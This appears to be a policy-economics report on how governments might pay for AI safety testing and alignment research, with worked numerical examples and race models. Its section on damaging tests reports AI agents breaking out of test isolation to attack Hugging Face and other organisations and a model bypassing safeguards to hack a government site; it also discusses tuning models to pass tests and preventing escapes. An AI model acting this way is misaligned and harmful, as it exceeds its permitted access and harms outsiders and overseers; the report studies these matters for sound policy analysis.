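When AI developers hire their own auditors, the auditors may approve too much because they are competing for the developers' business. Brundage and colleagues point to examples from financial auditing, Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or tolerated huge frauds, and list other ways to pay for audits. Insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, could hire the auditors. A regulator could hire them using a common fund, or an independent body could pay them from an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

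The levy seems the best fit for the invented example. It makes the industry pay for its own gains from the test, and it stops a developer from choosing its own tester. The government could then add money for the part of the test's value that goes to the public. The main risk is that a levy or a compulsory audit would hurt small companies most, and some might abandon a product because they couldn't afford the audit.

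Some obstacles to independent testing are legal. Researchers who look for security flaws may have to break a developer's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues supported safe harbours, which protect these researchers from legal action. Safe harbours can lead to more testing at almost no public cost, so governments should consider them before paying for tests of publicly available models.

### Results that are secret, out of date or misleading

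Some results are too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could help an attacker, and developers already withhold some of this material. Publishing test questions creates a different problem, because developers can train their models on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore distinguish publishing a benchmark's questions, which makes it less valid, from publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them, which makes it more valid.

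A disclosure condition for AI tests should therefore be narrower than the one for drilling in Western Australia, where companies hand over everything. The tester could publish its method, its main findings and the test's limits, and give the dangerous details only to the regulator. Independent reviewers can check that a developer isn't using safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. For example, METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

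Secrecy still reduces the value of the test. If the rivals in the invented example learned nothing, the external value would fall from 5 million to 3 million and the matching rate from 81 to 71 per cent. The test would still be worth its cost, because most of its value comes from protecting the public. A regulator could share the details with rivals whose models are likely to have the same fault.

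Test results also go out of date because developers update their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Suppose the 6.2 million in the example builds up evenly over a year. If an update makes the result useless after three months, the test is worth only 1.55 million, which is less than its cost. The result has to stay valid for almost four months for the test to be worth running.

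A payer can keep the result current by funding repeated checks as well as the first test. If a partly automated check costs 0.4 million and renews the result for three months, the first test and three checks together cost 3.2 million and keep the full value of 6.2 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar pattern, with occasional deep reviews of how a company is run, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the parts that change quickly. They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

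Tests become less informative as models improve. Esposito and Zhang cite the language benchmark SuperGLUE, on which models reached superhuman scores within eighteen months of its release. A question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage, so each improvement in the models makes some questions useless. Writing replacements takes better experts, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of replacements rises at an increasing rate as models improve. If they are right, a payer with a fixed annual budget will get a weaker test each year.

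Developers can also tune a model to a test, which makes it pass without making it safer and can make the result much less valuable. The trial in the ten-firm example was worth 8.2 to each firm and wrongly passed 10 per cent of the technologies that didn't work. If tuning raised that share to 50 per cent, the trial would be worth only 2.6 to each firm, or 26 to all ten, which is less than its cost of 50. At about 69 per cent it would be worth nothing, because a pass would no longer be a good enough reason to adopt the technology.

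The usual way to stop developers from tailoring their models to a test is to keep its questions secret. Dave and colleagues studied this in a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. In some runs, language models play the developers' strategy teams. Developers learn from their scores which skills each benchmark rewards and invest in those skills. When the evaluator withheld the questions and the weight given to each skill, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the outcome partly reflects how they set it up. Still, the result gives a payer reason to check whether a secret test measures what users need.

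The form of payment also affects tuning. A refund paid only if the model passes, like the one Artola Velasco and colleagues proposed for drugs, would reward the developer for choosing an easy test and training the model for it. The payer should refund the same share whatever the result. It could pay independent testers for each problem they find, as software companies do for security flaws through bug bounty programmes. A bounty doesn't pay for a careful search that finds nothing, so the payer also needs to pay some testers for their time.

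### Tests that do damage

In 2026, some tests of AI models harmed outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR reported in August that the attack came from agents in a test of their hacking skills, and that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Straits Times' report on Britain's new funding for AISI, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, linked rising concern about AI safety to such incidents.

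The payer should subtract the expected harm from the external value, as it would for a pilot plant that might pollute a river. Suppose the hypothetical test has a 2 per cent chance of causing a break-in that costs other people 100 million. The expected harm is 2 million, so the maximum payment falls from 5 million to 3 million, and society's net gain before the shadow cost falls from 4.2 million to 2.2 million. If the chance were above 4.2 per cent, the expected harm would exceed the gain and nobody should run the test.

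As with other trials, the payer shouldn't subtract harm that the developer has to pay compensation for. It should also leave out harm that would have happened without the test. For example, The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. That harm came from developing the model and would have happened even if nobody had evaluated the finished product.

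Better isolation often costs less than giving up the test. Suppose spending another 0.3 million on separate networks and live monitoring cuts the chance of a break-in from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm falls by 1.5 million, and society's net gain rises from 2.2 million to 3.4 million. A developer that doesn't have to compensate victims has no financial reason to spend the 0.3 million, apart from protecting its reputation. The payer can refund the cost of the isolation and make the whole payment conditional on it. It can also require the developer to accept liability for damage, which gives the developer a reason to prevent escapes that the payer's rules didn't foresee.

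## Public money for AI safety research

Testing an AI model provides information about that model, while a research project produces a method, such as a way to train models not to deceive their users, that can work on many models, including ones that don't exist yet. But the method protects nobody until developers use it, so a funder has to estimate both the chance that the research succeeds and the chance that developers will use the result.

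Suppose a project costs 1 million and has a 25 per cent chance of producing a working method. Each of five developers would have to spend another 1 million to build the method into its models. Each adoption would prevent 3 million in harm, but only 0.8 million of that harm would fall on the developer itself. No developer would adopt the method, so the research would be worth nothing even if it succeeded.

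If the payer also gives each developer 0.2 million for adopting the method, all five can adopt it without losing money. The research costs 1 million, and a success is then worth 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 million to society, or 2.5 million on average. The adoption payments add only 0.25 million to the payer's average bill because they are made only after a success. A legal duty to adopt proven methods could replace the payments, but developers would then bear that cost.

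### What developers would pay for themselves

In May 2026, an international meeting in Singapore drew up a list of priorities for AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from developers, governments, universities and civil society. The list covers assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse, but not who should pay for the research. The table sorts some of the priorities by who would gain. This sorting is a judgment based on the spillover argument.

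| Research priority | Who gains most | What a developer would probably fund unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that work reliably and resist hijacking | The developer and its customers | Most of it |
| Keeping control of more capable models | The developer, its rivals and the public | Some of it |
| Tests that a model can't recognise as tests | Regulators and all developers | Some of it, for its own models |
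| Safeguards that survive retraining by outsiders | The public | Little, unless it lets outsiders download its models |
| Faster repair of critical software, and screening of DNA orders | The public | Very little |
| Ways to prove that a company or state is keeping its promises | Governments and rivals | Very little |

Doubts about reliability hold back sales of AI agents, so developers have a commercial reason to do the research in the first row of the table. Public money can do more in the lower rows. Participants at the meeting pointed out that companies lose little by sharing some safety results, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Developers could fund that work jointly, since none of them would lose an advantage.

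Some problems need no new research. Methods for keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems are fairly mature, and the main obstacle is that companies don't apply them consistently. The contributors in Singapore judged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Research grants would not address the cause of such incidents.

### The public programmes

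Britain's main programme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It funds alignment research, which studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The project launched in July 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. It has since grown to more than £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

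The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025. The average would be £450,000 if the whole fund had gone to the first 60 projects, but AISI planned a second round, so the true average is probably lower. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then wrote a full application (AISI, *How to apply*). AISI wants projects that prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems try to, or that produce systems that don't try (AISI, *Our priority research areas*).

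The project also gives researchers computing power. At the launch, the UK government offered up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits. Researchers can get advice from AISI's experts, and private investors may back work with commercial uses.

The project attracts matching money from other funders. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million and that the funded projects span eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute lists Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropic funders and the Australian government among the backers. Canada takes part through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Britain also has a separate programme called Safeguarded AI. Its teams include specialists in mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, according to *Funded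 projects* by ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research.

The US National Science Foundation and National Institute of Standards and Technology support TRAILS, a consortium of four universities, with $20 million. In August 2026 the consortium awarded just over $515,000 to five projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One project aims to make autonomous drones safer, and others study how people come to trust AI or help local governments with AI policy. Little of this overlaps with the British work on controlling advanced models.

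Some developers also pay for outside research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces grants of up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own platform for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company releases such models, so it gains directly from making them safer.

A grant should normally require publication, for the same reason that a drilling refund should. University researchers already have career reasons to publish, so the condition matters most for grants to companies. The payer should also ask for the code and for the results of failed experiments, which academics have less reason to write up. It may need to restrict publication of details that would help an attacker.

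### How much developers spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company's computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use.

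If 6 per cent of that sum went on safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety compute in six months. At $1.30 to the pound, this is about ten times the funding for the whole Alignment Project, before counting salaries. The estimate is rough because one week may not be typical, internal use includes work that isn't research, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

The share is still small compared with what others have proposed. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both.

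A fund of £27 million can matter even next to spending on this scale if it pays for work near the bottom of the table, because developers spend first on their own models and products. It would make no difference if it bought the same research they do. Outside researchers can also publish findings that embarrass a developer, so the companies that back the Alignment Project shouldn't influence which projects it chooses.

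### Whether grants add research

A grant adds the most if it brings in someone who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, such as a mathematician. If the funded project hires someone from another safety group, that group loses what the project gains. A grant may also pay a university to do what a developer was about to do anyway.

Suppose that 20 of 60 projects bring in new people, 25 employ people who would have done similar work with other money, and 15 repeat work that developers had planned. One third of the projects are then additional. At an average grant of £450,000, each additional project costs £1.35 million.

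The Alignment Project has a reasonable chance of attracting newcomers because it invites researchers from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. TRAILS wants its grants to help researchers win larger awards elsewhere. This is a sensible aim for a small grant, but later awards are a poor measure of success, just as sales were for American small-business grants.

The British grants are too recent for a useful evaluation. The two-stage selection could provide the data for one if AISI keeps the scores of applicants who narrowly missed an award, as the US Department of Energy did for the grants that Howell studied. An evaluator would then compare winners with near misses on

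- whether they did the proposed research anyway, and who paid for it;
- where each researcher worked before and after the decision;
- whether any developer used the results.

With 60 winners and 60 near misses, an evaluation could detect only large effects. If 85 per cent of winners and 60 per cent of near misses did the research, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. A difference of 10 points could easily be chance, so AISI should pool several rounds. Developers could also help by regularly reporting how they divide their compute, as Anthropic began to do in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An evaluator could then see whether a developer cuts its own safety work when it receives public money.

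### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of the research, which makes it cheaper and changes which projects need a grant. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week the company measured, twice the share for safety.

Suppose a safety project costs 1 million, with 0.8 million for coding and experiments and 0.2 million for people to check the results. It is worth 0.5 million to the developer and 2 million to others, so the developer won't run it without a refund of at least half the cost. If AI systems cut the cost of coding and experiments to 0.2 million, the whole project costs 0.4 million and the developer runs it unaided. A grant would then pay for a trial that would have happened anyway. A matching rate based on others' share of the value would still be 80 per cent, but the funder no longer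 needs to offer it.

The case for grants for work that no developer would do has become stronger, because the same budget now pays for two and a half times as many projects. But human checking has risen from a fifth of a project's cost to half. Grants may therefore be most useful for checking results, especially when an AI system has produced safety research about systems like itself.

Falling costs may also make it better to wait. If the project will cost 0.4 million in two years, waiting saves 0.6 million, so it is better to wait only if the method would be worth less than 0.3 million a year in the meantime. The value of starting early could be large, because research that arrives after the dangerous stage comes too late to protect anyone. In the scenario used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every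 later stage of development by almost two thirds.

### When better safety methods lower the risk

Developers may respond to a better safety method by building or releasing more dangerous models. Suppose the chance of a serious accident equals a danger factor times the square of a model's capability, and a new method halves the danger factor.

| | Danger factor | Capability | Chance of an accident |
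|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 0.0004 | 10 | 4% |
| New method, same capability | 0.0002 | 10 | 2% |
| New method, slightly more capable model | 0.0002 | 12 | 2.9% |
| New method, much more capable model | 0.0002 | 15 | 4.5% |

The method lowers the risk as long as developers raise capability to less than about 14.1. A larger increase is likely if a developer bears little of the harm, because it then has little reason to keep the gain as safety. A developer that releases any model with a risk below a fixed limit will also use up the gain. If its limit is 4 per cent, it can now raise capability to 14.1, which leaves the risk unchanged.

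This isn't an argument against the research, because users also gain from more capable models, and without the method the same models would be twice as dangerous. But a payer that wants less risk has to tighten the limit when safety improves, for example by making the adoption payment conditional on a limit of 2 per cent instead of 4.

### Subsidising computing power

Governments can make safety research cheaper by paying for compute, but developers can use the same chips to build more capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's performance p, relative to its rivals' performance, sets its chance of winning a prize. Its safety s is the odds that it causes no disaster:

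p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α / p^θ

A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. Jensen and colleagues connect θ to the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). The next table starts from a developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and sets α and β to 0.5.

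| Value of θ | Change in the odds when compute doubles | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | None | 80% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% |

Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition applies when identical developers compete. Cheaper compute makes them safer if θ is less than α/β, and less safe if θ is greater. A general compute subsidy therefore reduces safety if the difficulty of controlling models grows faster than the safety gained from extra compute. Nobody has measured θ for advanced models, so a payer can't be confident that general subsidies are safe.

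Credits given only for safety work can still increase capability research, because a developer that receives ten units of safety compute can move ten units of its own to capability research and report the same safety total as before. Credits for university researchers largely avoid this problem. For developers, the payer could refund only safety compute above what they used before, which requires figures like those Anthropic has begun to publish.

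#### Helping only one developer

A government might prefer to help the most careful developer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to any one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But when a more capable model is much harder to make safe, a modest discount on one developer's compute lowers overall safety, while a very large one raises it.

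The effect of a modest subsidy also depends on who receives it. If θ is fairly high, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer than its rival, because a wider lead takes pressure off the leader. If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap makes the weaker one cut corners on safety. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually improves safety, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often reduces it.

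Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Many participants chose it even when the risk to themselves was highest. A game can't show how a company's board would decide, but the result is a reason to worry that a subsidised developer's rivals may take more risks if they fall behind.

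Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so they are patterns that have not been proven. The strongest result, about very large subsidies, also assumes that developers gain nothing from performance beyond winning the race. In practice, a government would struggle to judge which developer is the most careful, and a subsidy that ended competition would create a monopoly. Offering every developer the same payment for adopting a specific method avoids both problems.

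### When free safety work replaces private work

Companies that use AI models in their products also spend money on safety, and may spend less if someone else does the work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, which pay for errors such as bad advice to customers. The provider can make the model safer for every firm, and each firm can add its own safety training.

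In the model, each firm has a target for total safety training and tops up whatever the provider supplies. Suppose the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so each firm adds 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 70, the firms cut theirs to 30 and the total stays at 100. The subsidy saves the firms money, but it makes products safer only if it raises the provider's contribution above 100.

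If the state instead halves the firms' training costs, the target rises to about 141, assuming the cost of errors falls in proportion to the amount of training. The state therefore has to subsidise whoever does the last unit of safety work. Subsidising the provider raises safety when the provider does all of this work. Tsoy also finds that providers may invest too little because access fees don't give them the full benefit, and suggests funding part of the subsidy with a tax on the industry.

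A free method from public research could displace private work in the same way, but the extent depends on the kind of risk. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that hurt a firm's reputation and excludes catastrophes. Firms have much less reason to guard against harm to the public, so there is less private work for public research on those risks to displace.

Some economists worry that safety rules could have a similar effect. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak rule can lower total safety. This does not happen in Tsoy's model, and Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of investment costs and lack of competition between firms. A strict rule in Tsoy's model can still drive the provider out of the market.

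### Safety research during a race

Developers that race each other may gain less from safety research than the researchers expect. Gan's model has three developers racing to build an AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Its starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are illustrative judgments rather than estimates from data.

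In Gan's model, each developer initially spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety. If a rule raises every developer's share to 25 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Five times as much safety compute produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge, because returns diminish and half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute. By Gan's formulas, that extra knowledge would cut the risk to about 46 per cent if the developers kept the same pace. The risk probably stays higher because they race faster once the danger is lower.

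If the developers agreed on a common pace instead, the same stage would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent. This suggests that safety research is a poor substitute for slowing down, though the exact figures depend on the scenario. The White House accord of September 2026 requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

Safety research can also advance capabilities directly, since a model that is easier to understand or direct can be more useful. Gan's race model allows a rough check on how much this matters. Moving one percentage point of compute into safety lowers the total danger over the race by about 0.09, from a starting value of 1.39, while moving one point into capability research raises it by about 0.01. Safety work could therefore advance capabilities as fast as capability research does and still reduce the risk. But this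 result depends on the model's high returns to the first few points of safety compute and assumes that developers don't speed up in response. A cautious funder would start with research that has few uses in building stronger models, such as ways to verify promises or repair critical software.

Extra safety work also needs compute, which a developer can take from customers or from capability research. In Gan's paper on dividing compute, taking it from customers cuts the risk from 75 to about 51 per cent, but gives up roughly two months of customer services and leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than paying customers. Gan finds that, with a share that high, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less. A payer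 could therefore subsidise safety work on the condition that the developer cuts its capability research by the same amount.

#### Research that makes restraint easier

Safety research may do more good if it persuades developers to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by letting capability grow only as fast as safety.

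Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and d the yearly growth in their profits when both race. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant while capability is ahead. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, both earn more by pacing than by racing when

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × d.

The table uses a profit growth of 10 per cent a year.

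| Speed of safety progress | Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Risk above which pacing pays | Better for both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | Racing |
| 0.8 | 3% | 2% | Pacing |
| 0.8 | 1% | 2% | Racing |

In the second row, public research has sped up safety progress, so the firms give up less growth by pacing and both prefer it. In the third, research has also made it less dangerous to run ahead of safety, so racing is profitable again. Work on society's resilience to AI failures may also encourage racing if it protects the firms' profits as well as the public.

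Even when both firms would prefer to pace themselves, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. Secrecy worsens the problem because a firm that can hide its latest models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Spending on monitoring what developers have built internally could therefore slow a race more than spending the same amount on another safety method.
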